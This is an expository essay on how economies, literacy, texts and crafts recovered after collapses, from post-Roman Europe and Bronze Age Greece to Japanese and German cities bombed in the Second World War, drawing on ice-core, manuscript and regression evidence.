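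The lead record starts falling even earlier. Roman silver came mostly from lead ore, and smelting it put lead into the air, some of which fell with the snow on Greenland. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) dates these layers to within a year or two. Emissions were high from 17 BC until the 160s, when an epidemic, probably smallpox, spread through the empire. They then dropped and did not substantially recover until about 750. *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2019) uses 13 ice cores and finds that emissions stayed above their Roman level for several decades in the late eighth century, when miners were busy at Melle in western France and in Derbyshire. Emissions dropped sharply again after 815.

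The initial fall in lead came three centuries before the western empire ended, so the empire's end cannot have caused it. Lead is also a better measure of silver mining than of the whole economy. By the third century the standard silver coin was less than 4% silver, and the government then moved to a currency mainly of gold and copper, so it needed less new silver. The amount of lead in the ice depended on where the mines were, since those in northern Spain and Germany affected it two to five times as strongly as those in southern Spain. People could also have melted down old metal, although *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* notes that recycling may pollute about as much as smelting.

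Peat bogs, which also collect lead from the air, suggest a later recovery. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compared the lead in 19 peat records with about 7,000 ore samples and counted how many ore sources matched each peat sample. The average fell from 122 for 50 BC to AD 250 to 63 for 250 to 500 and 42 for 500 to 1000, but had risen to about 130 for 1300 to 1500. The count is only a rough guide to how much metal people produced, and the 500 to 1000 average covers too long a period to show the brief peak before 815.

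Morris's index combines scores for energy use per person, the size of the largest city, military power, and information technology. The western total fell from 43.3 in AD 100 to 28.5 in 700. It was 41.0 in 1700 and 50.6 in 1800, so with steady growth between those dates it would have passed the Roman level in the 1720s. Morris thinks the scores are probably accurate to within 10%. An error of that size in the Roman score alone would move the date to the 1660s or the 1760s.

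Of the index's 14.8-point fall, 8.2 points come from the size of the largest city. Energy use per person fell by only about a fifth, a figure Morris calls a guess, and regained its Roman level in the seventeenth century. Morris also scores only the most developed region of "the West" at each date, which included Italy in AD 100 but consisted of Egypt, Syria and Iraq by 700. The index is therefore weak evidence of how far Gaul or Britain fell.

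### Britain and the Aldborough core

Potters in Britain stopped using the wheel early in the fifth century and did not use it again for almost 300 years. Ward-Perkins (2005), in *A Return to Prehistory?*, finds this hard to believe, since the wheel is a practical tool with no particular cultural meaning. Potters probably gave it up because too few customers were left to support a specialist.

The rich could still get fine things. In the early seventh century, mourners at Sutton Hoo in eastern England buried a ruler with silver dishes from the eastern Mediterranean, superb local jewellery and a wheel-turned pottery bottle. The bottle was probably an imported luxury, although a peasant in Roman Britain would have found it ordinary.

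Ward-Perkins argues that the British economy was simpler in the fifth and sixth centuries than it had been when the Romans invaded in AD 43. At the time of the invasion, southern Britain had regional pottery industries, silver coins and coastal trading settlements, and it imported wine from Gaul. It regained all of these only around 700, when Ipswich had a large pottery industry and London and Southampton were becoming ports. Southern Britain thus took three centuries to return to its pre-Roman level of economic complexity.

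Roman specialization may have made the fall worse. Wales, Brittany and Asturias in northern Spain had been among the least developed parts of the western empire, but they held out better than richer regions. In a blog post about Ward-Perkins's book, Lorenzo (2009) attributes this to basic skills being more widespread there. Someone who has always bought pots from a distant factory may not know how to make one.

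The break may have been less sudden than Ward-Perkins suggests. An article on the website Brewminate identifies pottery in Britain from the late fourth to the early sixth century and describes the late Roman industry as inventive. The strongest evidence against a sudden break comes from metalworking in northern England. For *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (2025), Loveluck, Millett and colleagues drilled a core from an old river channel 500 metres from Aldborough, a Roman town in Yorkshire. Smoke from nearby furnaces had left metal in the mud. They measured the metals in two-centimetre slices and compared them with titanium, which comes from natural dust, to separate pollution from ordinary soil.

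Iron pollution dipped only slightly in the early to mid fifth century and then rose until the mid-sixth. It fell sharply over the following decades and recovered in the early seventh century. Lead pollution was already low before Roman rule ended and later rose a little. Metalworkers apparently kept choosing ores and burning coal as they had under the Romans.

The main weakness is the dating, because the margin of error before about 1100 is so wide that the team identifies only trends lasting several decades. Loveluck and colleagues trust the early part of the core mainly because the later part matches written evidence of booms, wars and epidemics. They conclude that "islands" of metalworking communities survived, a much weaker claim than that of the journal's press statement, *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left*.

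Iron and pottery could easily have fared differently. Every farming district needed knives and ploughshares, and Aldborough had ore and coal nearby, whereas a large pottery needed thousands of customers, many of them far away. The core is good evidence against a total collapse of industry but is compatible with the disappearance of coins and wheel-made pots across the rest of the country.

### Collapse or transformation

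Historians used to describe the end of the western empire as a violent catastrophe followed by a dark age. A review in World Archaeology traces the change of view to Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), which treated the years from 200 to the eighth century as a long transition. Brown thought the story of decline and fall left out the period's new beginnings, many of which modern Europeans still value. Other historians went further. Ward-Perkins, in *The End of The Roman Empire*, complains of a new orthodoxy in which Rome peacefully took in the barbarians as defenders and its culture quietly changed form.

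Part of the disagreement is about what to look at. Brown was mainly interested in religion and culture, which people can transform even as their living standards fall. Ward-Perkins counts pots, tiles and coins. Morris accepts Brown's account of culture but argues that it has led many historians to overlook a political and economic collapse.

Wickham agrees that economies became simpler but stresses how much regions differed. He argues that trade in a region depended heavily on whether a state still collected taxes there and how rich the local landowners were, because both created demand. Morris's dates support this emphasis on regional differences, with steep material decline visible by 450 in Britain, 500 in Gaul, 600 in Italy and Spain, and 700 in North Africa and around the Aegean. These dates span 250 years, so no single event in 476 can explain the decline. Egypt and Iraq kept their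 cities and irrigation systems and lost much less.

It is just as hard to argue that the transformation was painless. Morris reports that excavated sites in virtually every part of the empire, even Egypt, were poorer in the seventh century than in the second. But that comparison spans five centuries, and some of the losses came from the epidemics and civil wars of the second and third centuries, long before the barbarian kingdoms existed.

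### Ordinary people's health

Researchers still disagree about whether skeletons show a decline. In a 2005 study of measurements from across Europe, Nikola Koepke and Jörg Baten found that average height stagnated under the Roman Empire and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. Some of the research that Morris reviews supports this, finding that men in early imperial Italy were typically under 165 centimetres tall, shorter than Italians of the Iron Age or the Middle Ages. But other scholars think Romans grew taller in the first and second centuries, and Morris himself lists falling stature among the changes between 200 and 700.

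An improvement would make sense, because the population may have fallen to a half or a quarter of its Roman level, according to Times Higher Education. Each family could then farm more land, and fewer people lived in crowded, unhealthy cities. Wickham argues that peasants in some regions also became more independent as landlords lost power, which would have let them keep more of their harvest. But migration from northern areas where people were already taller could have raised the average height without anyone eating better.

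Height depends on food and disease in childhood, so a post-Roman peasant could be taller than a Roman ancestor and still have worse pots and a draughtier house. Which was better off depends on how one weighs food and freedom against goods.

An essay in Aeon argues that collapses look worse than they were because elites left most of the evidence. After Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up, for example, the tombs of ordinary people became richer and more common. The material evidence from the Roman West does not fit that pattern well, because cheap, useful goods disappeared while luxuries survived. A measure based on everyday pottery therefore mostly reflects what ordinary people lost, and it leaves out any benefit they got if a tax collector or slave-owner lost control over them.

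### Plague and cold in the sixth century

Further shocks came in the sixth century. Large volcanic eruptions in 536 and 540 dimmed the sun and began a cold period that lasted into the second half of the seventh century. Plague reached Egypt in 541 and Constantinople, Justinian's capital, a year later. The same bacterium caused the Black Death eight centuries later. Outbreaks continued until about 750.

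Historians disagree about how many people this first plague killed. Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* (2017) suggests it may have killed up to half the empire's population. Lee Mordechai and colleagues, in *The Justinianic Plague: An inconsequential pandemic?* (2019), found no matching break in papyri, inscriptions, coins or pollen. Critics reply that such evidence can miss mass deaths, and they point to a law of 544 in which Justinian forbade workers to demand two or three times their old pay. England's government also tried to hold down wages after the Black Death.

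Geneticists have found the plague bacterium in a sixth-century grave in eastern England, so the plague certainly reached Britain. Loveluck and colleagues suggest that the fall in metal pollution at Aldborough after about 550 may be the first economic trace of the plague in the north-east. They call the cause uncertain, and the core's dates are too imprecise to tie the fall to a particular epidemic.

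The effect of the cold is also hard to isolate. Delile and colleagues attribute the low lead emissions of the early Middle Ages jointly to cold, plague and political weakness. The decline in Britain and Gaul was visible by 500, before either the cold or the plague, so neither can have started it, but both may have deepened or prolonged it. In Italy, both coincided with Justinian's long war to retake the peninsula, which makes their separate effects even harder to distinguish.

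### What rebuilding rested on

Farming never stopped. Most western fields depended on rain, so unlike Egypt's, they did not need a state to dredge canals. Watermills and heavier ploughs became more common after 200, especially in the north.

Local authority also survived. Bishops, many of them from old landowning families, ran towns and negotiated with the new kings. The Church supplied literate officials and copied some ancient books, though many others disappeared. Kings and lords later became important customers for new industries. Aldborough produced iron and lead on a large scale in the ninth century, and Loveluck and colleagues think it may have been a royal centre by then.

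The conquering kings were adversaries, but they lived off the land they had taken, so they gained when farms and towns revived.

Survivors could also learn lost skills from neighbours who had kept them. In the 670s, the founder of the monastery at Wearmouth in northern England brought masons from Gaul to build a stone church. The eastern empire and the Islamic states remained richer than most of western Europe for centuries, which gave Italian merchants wealthy trading partners, and by 1300 Italy was catching up with Egypt in wealth.

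Much of the new trade followed different routes from the old. Ports grew up around the North Sea from about 700, and traders were carrying lead from the Pennine hills to Scandinavia by the first half of the ninth century. New mines mattered too, including those at Rammelsberg in Germany, outside the old empire, where miners began to extract silver in 968.

### An empire that never returned

China's Han empire also fell in the third century, but later dynasties reunited the country. In Morris's index, the eastern score fell from 34.2 in AD 1 to 29.5 in 200, and had passed its AD 1 level by 600, soon after reunification. Most of the final jump came from the size of the largest city, so it partly reflects the return of an imperial capital. Even so, the eastern score recovered more than a thousand years before the western one.

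Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's failure to rebuild its empire helped it in the long run. Rival states had to compete for money, soldiers and skilled people. A ruler who needed loans had to bargain with merchants, and a thinker banned by one government could move to another country. Scheidel examines later attempts to dominate Europe, from Justinian's to Napoleon's, and finds that history would usually have had to change a great deal for one of them to succeed.

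The Industrial Revolution began more than 1,200 years after the last western emperor, so many other causes could have contributed to it, including coal, colonies and science. Competition between states also brought frequent and destructive wars. India was often divided among rival states and did not industrialize first, so political division was clearly not enough to produce Europe's later growth, though it may have been necessary.

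If Scheidel is right, the lack of an empire may have slowed Europe's return to Roman levels of output and city size but made it easier to surpass them. Europeans regained those levels under kingdoms, city-states and parliaments, without restoring Roman rule.

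## Written and technical knowledge after collapse: Greece and Rome

A society can lose a skill while the people who have it are still alive, if nobody pays them to use it or teach it. After the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for three or four centuries. People in Western Europe kept writing after the Roman Empire fell, but for about two hundred years hardly anyone there copied the old pagan books, and builders gave up the kind of concrete that roofs the Pantheon. Writing and concrete both came back in a different form, but most of the books were lost for good.

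### Why Linear B disappeared

The Greek palaces kept their accounts in Linear B, a script of about 200 signs that stood for syllables or whole words such as "man". Scribes scratched the signs into damp clay and left the tablets unfired because they needed the records only briefly. Only the tablets that accidental fires baked hard have survived, as World History Encyclopedia's *Linear B Script* explains. Archaeologists have more than 5,000 examples in clay but have found very few at smaller settlements.

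Differences in handwriting give a rough count of the writers. At Pylos, in south-western Greece, *Scribal Organization and Palatial Activity* (1984) identifies 25 writers securely and seven more tentatively. Cartledge and Spawforth think that about 50 scribes worked there at any one time, and about 100 at Knossos on Crete.

Nearly everything the Mycenaeans wrote in Linear B was for the palace administration. *Aegean Bronze Age literacy and its consequences* points out that they did not display writing in public, unlike people in the Near East, and that scribes trained newcomers one at a time. Spelling and layout are so similar at Knossos, Pylos and Mycenae that some scholars have suspected a strict scribal school. Palaima's *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy* (1987) presents this argument alongside points in favour of wider literacy. The signs have curves that are easier to draw in ink than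 to scratch in clay, so people may also have written on papyrus or leather that has since rotted. But if many people outside the palaces had used the script, they would have had no obvious reason to stop when the palaces burned. EncycloSearch's *Linear B Script* dates the script's final abandonment to around 1100 BC.

Estimates of Greece's population loss range from 40% to 60%. Kemp, in *The rewards of ruin*, thinks such figures are probably too high because people who moved away can be mistaken for people who died. Even a 60% loss would probably have left some scribes alive, but they had no reason to train successors once there were no palace flocks and rations to record.

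Dickinson's book review, *Exploring writing systems and practices in the Late Bronze Age Aegean*, contrasts Greece with Cyprus, where people kept writing through the same period. Cypriots had used their script on a wider range of objects than the Greeks had, including bowls and small clay balls, and they still used a syllabic script in the third century BC. The island's towns also came through the crisis better than the Greek palaces did, so wider use may not be the only reason the script survived.

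The Greeks regained writing by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, traders from the coast of what is now Lebanon, probably by the early eighth century BC. The Phoenician alphabet had 22 letters, all consonants. Some stood for sounds that Greek did not have, and the Greeks used these for vowels. *Aleph*, a catch in the throat, became *alpha*, the vowel "a". A learner now needed about two dozen letters instead of 200 signs, and writing was no longer limited to people who worked for a palace. Some of the earliest surviving Greek inscriptions are lines of verse on drinking cups and jugs.

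The alphabet did not help later Greeks read the old Linear B tablets, which stayed unreadable until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. The tablets are in Greek and mention Zeus, Hera and Poseidon, so the language and the gods' names had passed down by word of mouth. Nobody has found a poem, a law or a treatise in Linear B, so later Greeks may have lost little except old accounts when they lost the script.

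### How Latin and Greek books survived

Latin was much safer than Linear B, because the Church used it in all the kingdoms that replaced the western empire, but the works of pagan authors were less safe. *Scribes and Scholars*, Reynolds and Wilson's history of how classical texts survived, finds that people on the Continent virtually stopped copying these works between about 550 and 750. Monks also washed the ink off old pages to reuse them. At Bobbio in northern Italy, one monk wrote Augustine's commentary on the Psalms over Cicero's *De republica*, and the faint writing underneath is now the only copy of most of that work. The monks did this because they needed parchment, not out of any particular hostility to Cicero, and they erased unwanted Christian books too.

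Demand for the classics revived first in Ireland and England, where Latin was a foreign language and churchmen had to learn it from books. Benedict Biscop, the founder of Wearmouth who brought masons from Gaul, also returned from the fifth of his six journeys to Italy with a huge number of books. By the eighth century York had one of the best libraries in Europe. In 782 Charlemagne, who ruled most of western Europe, invited Alcuin, the head of York's school, to run his palace school.

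Charlemagne needed trained priests and officials, and their schools needed books. Scribes searched out ancient manuscripts, mostly in Italy, and copied them in a small, clear script that readers across the empire could learn. Reynolds and Wilson credit this campaign with saving most of the Latin literature that survives. Declercq, in *Comment on "How Science Survived"*, reports that 500 manuscripts survive from the years 500 to 750 and 7,000 from the Carolingian empire between 751 and 900, a rise from two a year to nearly 47. Production probably rose by less than this, because later librarians threw out many of the older books once their script had become hard to read.

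Even after this campaign, some works existed in only one copy. Five books of Livy's history of Rome survive because a single fifth-century manuscript, which no one had copied, lasted until the sixteenth century.

The eastern empire survived, but by the middle of the sixth century only Constantinople and Alexandria still had major schools. Very few manuscripts of any kind remain from the next three centuries. In the ninth century, Byzantine scholars began copying old books in a more compact script, and our texts of almost every surviving Greek author depend on copies made then or shortly after. Books were expensive. Arethas, later an archbishop, paid 14 gold pieces for a copy of Euclid when a junior civil servant earned 72 a year.

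Byzantine libraries also continued to lose books. In the ninth century, the scholar Photius summarized books he had read, and the works of about 20 of the 33 historians he discusses have since disappeared.

Translators preserved a different selection of texts. In late antiquity, Christian schools at Nisibis and Edessa, near the empire's eastern frontier, translated Aristotle into Syriac, and later translators turned many Syriac versions into Arabic. Undark's *The Long Strange Voyage of Ancient Scientific Texts* (2019) describes how rich families in Baghdad paid for Arabic translations from the late eighth century, beginning with Euclid's *Elements*. The most careful translator, Hunain ibn Ishaq, looked for Greek manuscripts in Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt, and compared as many as possible before correcting a faulty version. Several books of Apollonius's work on conic sections survive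 only in Arabic.

From the twelfth century, scholars in Spain and Italy translated Greek science and philosophy into Latin, partly from Arabic and partly from the original Greek. Aristotle and Galen became standard authors in the new universities. Readers in Baghdad had mostly wanted science, medicine and philosophy, so the survival of Greek poetry and drama depended almost entirely on Byzantium.

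### How much literature disappeared

People often say that 1% of ancient literature survives. Pearse (2009), in *Reference for the claim that only 1% of ancient literature survives*, reports hearing from the classicist N. G. Wilson that the figure came from the Renaissance scholar Pietro Bembo. In a modern version of the claim, the librarian Rudolf Blum thought that "perhaps" 1% of pagan Greek works had survived. Blum relied on a 1948 count of about 2,000 Greek authors known by name. Complete works survived for 136 of them (6.8%), and fragments for another 127. Because the count covered authors rather than works and left out authors whose names are lost, the 1% is an informed guess at how much lower the survival rate for all works would be.

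In a more recent estimate, Reviel Netz tried to include the forgotten authors by projecting how many writers there had been from how often ancient sources mention different ones. Gibson and Whitton (2024) summarize the results in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a guide to Latin literature.

| Greek authors from before AD 200 | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| All who had written literature | 30,000 |
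| Those whose works still circulated in 200 | 10,000 |
| Those whose works still circulated in the ninth century | 500–1,000 |
| Those with a whole work, or a whole book of one, today | 200 |

On these figures, about 2% of the authors whom people could still read in 200 CE have left us anything substantial. But the Roman Empire's collapse can't explain the whole loss, because two-thirds of all Greek authors had already dropped out of circulation by 200, while the empire was intact. Papyrus rolls wore out, so an unpopular book could disappear in peacetime because nobody replaced it. A work that nobody wanted when parchment replaced papyrus in the third and fourth centuries might also never have been copied onto the more durable material.

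The Latin figures are weaker. Gibson and Whitton count about 100 authors or anonymous works from before 200 that survive whole or in large part, and about 270 more authors in fragments. They assume the Greek survival rate of 5% also applies to Latin, which gives a total of at least 7,400 Latin authors, so the total isn't independent evidence of how much Latin writing was lost.

Popular authors' works survived at a much higher rate than average. In the 90s AD the teacher Quintilian recommended nearly 60 Latin writers to students, and more than a third of them survive in whole works or whole books. Survival was still uneven, since Cicero is the only one of Quintilian's 14 orators with whole works or books surviving. Knox and McKeown (2013), in *Lost writings of Latin literature*, note that Cicero wrote three-quarters of the Latin we have from his period.

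Popularity helped because it produced copies. If each copy of a text has a chance s of surviving, and the copies survive or perish independently, the chance that at least one of n copies lasts is

1 − (1 − s)^n

The geologist John Cisne applied this in 2005 to parchment books from Charlemagne's time, of which perhaps one in seven survives. A text with one copy has a 14% chance of surviving, and a text with a dozen has an 84% chance. Cisne also modelled copying and loss over time, using four textbooks by the English monk Bede, and estimated that a work of this kind had at most a 7% chance of being lost entirely. The model predicts the loss of two or three of the 35 other works that Bede listed, and three have disappeared.

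Declercq objects that Bede's textbooks were central to Carolingian education, that the model greatly underestimates the number of copies, and that manuscripts did not perish at a constant rate. Declercq's figures also cast doubt on the assumption that copies were lost independently of one another. Of more than 6,000 medieval books that scholars can trace to particular British libraries, nearly half come from 14 of about 500 libraries. Books in the same building tended to survive or perish together, so a dozen copies in one monastery protected a text much less than a dozen in different countries.

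Many medieval tales of knights and heroes survive even though most of the manuscripts containing them were lost. Researchers estimated the losses with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?* reports their conclusion that 9% of the manuscripts and 68% of the works survive. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) simulated centuries of copying and destruction for French tales alone, and estimated that up to 60% of the works and 99% of the manuscripts had disappeared.

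### Roman concrete and practised skill

A scribe can copy a building manual without being able to build. Workers learn much of a craft by practice, including how wet a mix should feel and when it is safe to remove the timber supports. That knowledge disappears when the last people who have it die without training anyone.

Roman builders made concrete from lime, volcanic ash and lumps of stone or brick. The ash reacts with the lime, so the mixture hardens even under water. The architect Vitruvius described this in the 20s BC, named the area around the Bay of Naples as a source of the ash, and gave a recipe for harbour works of two parts ash to one part lime. About 150 years later, Hadrian's builders used concrete for the 43-metre-wide dome of the Pantheon in Rome, with heavy stone in the lower parts and light pumice near the top. Vitruvius wrote too early to describe that dome, and he says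 little about concrete vaults. He may also have left out part of the ordinary method. He tells builders to soak the lime in water first, but chemists who have analysed Roman concrete think builders often mixed it in dry and hot, which may help cracks seal themselves.

Vitruvius's text survived the collapse well. Scribes at Charlemagne's palace made one of the best surviving copies around 800, and Reynolds and Wilson count Vitruvius among the writers whose survival was no longer in doubt by about 900. At about the same time as the scribes made their copy, Charlemagne's builders were finishing the palace chapel at Aachen, which has a stone dome roughly 15 metres across.

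The craft of building giant concrete vaults had been fading since long before the last western emperor. These vaults required an emperor's budget, huge timber frames, a supply of volcanic ash and crews who had done the work before. Rome's last ones date from the early fourth century. After that, emperors put up most of their grand buildings elsewhere, especially in Constantinople, where builders vaulted in brick. Two generations without a large commission would have left nobody who had worked on one. Masons kept making ordinary lime mortar because every stone church needed it.

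The date when later builders matched the Romans depends on the measure. By 1436 Florence's cathedral had a dome about as wide as the Pantheon's, but its builders used brick instead of concrete. By the seventeenth century, Dutch builders were mixing lime with ground volcanic rock from the Rhineland for work under water. In the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton, preparing to build a lighthouse on a reef off Plymouth, tested limes from different places and found that the ones that set under water came from limestone containing clay. Vitruvius had not known this, and it meant that builders no longer needed volcanic ash. Builders did not make concrete domes wider than the Pantheon's until the twentieth century, when they reinforced them with steel.

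Ancient texts survived when there were many copies in separate places and people still had a use for them. Crafts survived only where people kept practising them, which is a problem for modern proposals to store written knowledge for survivors. A craft could spread quickly if someone who knew it could teach it in person. By the traditional account, Chinese prisoners captured in 751 taught Arabs to make paper, and Baghdad had paper before the end of the century. Baghdad's officials and translators had an immediate use for it, whereas there was no demand at Aachen for another building like the Pantheon.

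## Bombed cities and defeated economies after the Second World War

During the Second World War, Allied bombers destroyed about 40% of the homes in Germany's larger cities and almost half of the buildings in the 66 Japanese cities they targeted. Japan's bombed cities caught up with its other cities within about twenty years, but East Germany's bombed cities did not catch up. Output per person in both West Germany and Japan passed its pre-war level in the mid-1950s. The victors still occupied Germany and Japan when rebuilding began, and at first they meant to keep German industry small, so recovery also depended on their decision to allow it.

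### How Japanese cities caught up

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. The bombing makes a good test of recovery because it hit these cities unevenly, leaving about 80% of them almost untouched. American planners spared Kyoto because they thought destroying a historic city might strengthen Japan's will to resist, and Sapporo was too far north for most of their bombers. On 9 August 1945, cloud hid Kokura, the primary target for the second atomic bomb, so the crew dropped it on Nagasaki.

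In the 66 targeted cities, the bombing killed about 300,000 people and left 40% of the population homeless. A single raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 killed at least 80,000. But most of the fall in city populations came from people leaving temporarily, mainly because they had nowhere to live. Deaths averaged only 1% of residents in the 144 cities that recorded any, while some cities lost as much as half their people, counting refugees. The number of buildings destroyed per resident strongly predicted how much a city shrank between 1940 and 1947, and deaths per resident added no clear predictive power.

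To find out whether the bombing had lasting effects, Davis and Weinstein fitted the equation

growth 1947–1960 = constant + λ × (growth 1940–1947) + other influences

where growth is the change in the logarithm of a city's share of the population. If λ is 0, a city that shrank in the war stayed smaller. If λ is −1, it later regained everything it had lost relative to other cities. (In the regression for plague-hit European cities, −1 had the opposite meaning.) Wartime growth also reflected influences other than bombing, such as new arms factories, so the economists used only the part of it that destruction and deaths could predict.

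Davis and Weinstein estimated λ at −1.05 for 1960, with a standard error of 0.10, which implies complete recovery within 15 years. But American bombers may have hit fast-growing cities harder, and those cities would have grown quickly after the war anyway. When they allowed for growth before the war, λ was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965. These estimates suggest that bombed cities had made up about three-quarters of their lost growth by 1960 and all of it by 1965, although the 1965 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shortfall of more than a quarter.

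Like the plague study, this one measures relative recovery. But Japan's population grew by more than a quarter between 1940 and 1960, so a city that regained its old share of the national population had also passed its old size.

Government spending contributed little to the rebound. Reconstruction money went disproportionately to rural areas, and in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth that ranged from 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960. Davis and Weinstein attribute most of the recovery to locational fundamentals, such as plains, rivers and coasts, which bombs could not remove. They point out that most of Japan's most crowded regions in 1600 were still its most crowded in 1998. But the same pattern could arise if people simply kept moving to places where many others already lived.

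After wartime bombing, Japanese cities typically regained the particular industries they had before the war, according to Davis and Weinstein (2004). Those industries could have settled elsewhere even if the cities' people returned. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities to test for tipping points, which appear in some economic theories. In these theories, metalworks attract suppliers and trained workers, who attract more metalworks. The cluster refills after a small loss, but after a large one the remaining firms leave too, and the industry settles at a permanently lower level. If that had happened in Japan, the worst-hit industries would have recovered only partly, but Davis and Weinstein found no sign of this.

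The test assumes that tipping points are the same everywhere, so if a 40% loss would push manufacturing in Tokyo past its tipping point, it would do the same in Osaka. Tipping points that varied from city to city would be harder to detect.

### The return of central Hiroshima

Hiroshima could not rely on former residents in the same way. The atomic bomb exploded near the city centre on 6 August 1945, killed almost everyone within a kilometre and flattened nearly every building within two. The city government estimates that 140,000 people, out of a population of about 350,000, had died by the end of the year. About 137,000 people were living in the city in November. These figures imply that about 73,000 survivors had gone elsewhere and that deaths made up about two-thirds of the fall in population.

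Those who stayed were short of almost everything. Hiroshima for Peace's *Restarting from Ruins* describes families living in draughty huts and eating wild grasses to stretch a staple ration of about 315 grams a day. In July 1946 the city's schoolboys were on average 5.5 centimetres shorter than boys had been in 1940. Within weeks of the bombing, traders had set up black-market stalls in front of the railway station, and these fed people when official rations failed.

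Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, traced where people lived across 174 blocks of Hiroshima. Before the war, the centre was the most crowded part of the city. In November 1945 it was the emptiest, while the areas more than three kilometres from the atomic explosion held 142% of their earlier population. By 1950 the centre was again the most crowded.

The economists compared each block's growth from 1945 to 1950 with its loss from 1936 to 1945, again in logarithms, so −1 would mean that the old pattern had fully returned. Their estimate was −0.71. This means a block that had fallen to a tenth of its old density would typically have recovered to only about half its old density by 1950, relative to a block that had lost nobody. But people had already been moving out from the centre before the war, so a return to 1936 densities there is a demanding standard.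 When the economists accounted for the pre-war trend and the features of each block, the estimate was −0.83. Some of the block figures are estimates, because officials in those years counted people in larger areas, and Takeda and Yamagishi used destruction rates to divide those counts among blocks.

The city's total population took longer to recover. It was about 357,000 in 1955, slightly more than before the bomb, although the city began to absorb neighbouring municipalities around then. The population returned to its pre-war growth trend only after about twenty years.

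Natural advantages do not seem to explain why people went back to the centre. Hiroshima stands on a flat river delta with water always nearby, so its blocks have similar natural advantages. The centre's rebound looked stronger when the economists compared blocks with similar terrain and transport, but it should have looked weaker if those factors had caused the recovery. The bomb had also destroyed much of what people had built in the centre, including the castle. The area around the main railway station suffered less damage and had good transport, but it did not become the new centre.

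Cleared land may also have attracted builders, but it was probably not the main attraction. In Nagasaki the bomb hit the outskirts, so the city's centre should have shifted towards the ruins if builders had mainly wanted empty land, but the old pattern returned there too.

Takeda and Yamagishi therefore built a model in which people choose where to live and work partly because of where others will be. It has two main equations:

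productivity of a block = a × (jobs per square kilometre)^α

appeal of living in a block = b × (residents per square kilometre)^β

Here a and b stand for whatever makes a block useful or pleasant regardless of how many people are there, such as a good view. The exponents α and β measure the benefit of having other people nearby, such as more customers, shops and services. The economists estimated α at 0.19 and β at 0.18 from data for 1955 to 1975. At those values, doubling the density of jobs raises a block's productivity by about 14%, and doubling the density of residents raises its appeal by about as much.

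People in the model can move only occasionally, so they think about what a block will be like in future. Someone who expects the centre to fill up has a reason to open a shop there now, and the shop gives others a reason to come. The model reproduced the recovery by 1950 well, even though it was estimated using data from later years. When Takeda and Yamagishi set α and β to zero, the centre did not recover in the model.

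The same equations also allow a second outcome, in which people's expectations would again have proved correct. If everyone had expected the centre to stay empty, it would have, and a district near the port, home to the company now called Mazda, could have become the new centre.

Nobody recorded what Hiroshima's residents expected, so the account of why they settled on the old centre is partly guesswork. The city published a recovery plan, but its 1947 reconstruction budget covered only 2.5% of the estimated total cost. The tram lines and the castle site may have reminded people where the centre had been. Landowners kept their legal rights, but most residents had never owned land and many owners were dead. On one well-known shopping street, only 28% of the shops in 1958 were where they had been before the war.

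The second outcome shows that the centre could have stayed empty under the model's assumptions, but not how likely that was. It is also compatible with the earlier finding that Japanese industries had no visible tipping points, since researchers will rarely observe a city settling into a new pattern if survivors nearly always expect the old one to return.

### West and East German cities

German cities had a harder time recovering, and the border that divided the country after the war made a large difference. Air raids on Germany killed an estimated 410,000 people and left seven million homeless. *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities During World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2002) applied the test used on Japanese cities to 103 German ones, 81 in the west and 22 in the east. It measured damage by the share of housing destroyed, because death tolls for individual cities included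 prisoners, foreigners and refugees from elsewhere.

| Cities | Period of recovery | Share of relative loss reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1947–1960 | 76% |
| Japan | 1947–1965 | 103% |
| West Germany | 1946–1950 | 42% |
| West Germany | 1946–1963 | 52% |
| East Germany | 1946–1950 | None detected |
| East Germany | 1946–1964 | None detected |

The Japanese figures allow for growth before the war. Brakman and colleagues made a similar adjustment for Germany, and it barely changed their results.

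West German cities did better when measured against their own prewar size. Of the nineteen that lost more than a quarter of their people between 1939 and 1946, two had regained their 1939 population by the end of 1950, eight by the end of 1955 and sixteen by the end of 1960. Only West Berlin never did. Refugees are a large part of the reason. Almost 11 million Germans from lost territories and eastern Europe needed new homes in the two German states, so a bombed city could return to its old size and still have a smaller share of a larger population.

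In East Germany, five cities had lost more than 24% of their people, and four of them never regained their old populations. The East German estimates are based on only about twenty cities, so they are too imprecise to rule out some catching up, but recovery was clearly weaker than in the west.

Brakman and colleagues think government policy was the most likely cause of the difference. West Germany built 3.1 million homes between 1950 and 1961, and its governments aimed to restore the large cities. A quarter of federal housing money was allocated according to how much destruction each place had suffered. East Germany built only 0.5 million homes and steered workers towards new industrial towns such as Eisenhüttenstadt. Ruined sites were still visible in many eastern cities decades later.

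Causes other than bombing may explain some of the apparently slow recovery in the west. Nguyen, an economist at the University of Groningen, warns that heavily bombed cities may have declined later because the coal industry declined. Redding and Sturm (2008), in *The Costs of Remoteness*, found that West German cities near the new border grew much more slowly than others after the division because they had lost nearby markets. Brakman and colleagues saw a similar pattern, but it disappeared when they left out West Berlin. If Redding and Sturm are right, the border, which stayed in place, had a more persistent effect than the bombing, even though the bombing destroyed far more.

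### Vietnam, and losses that totals hide

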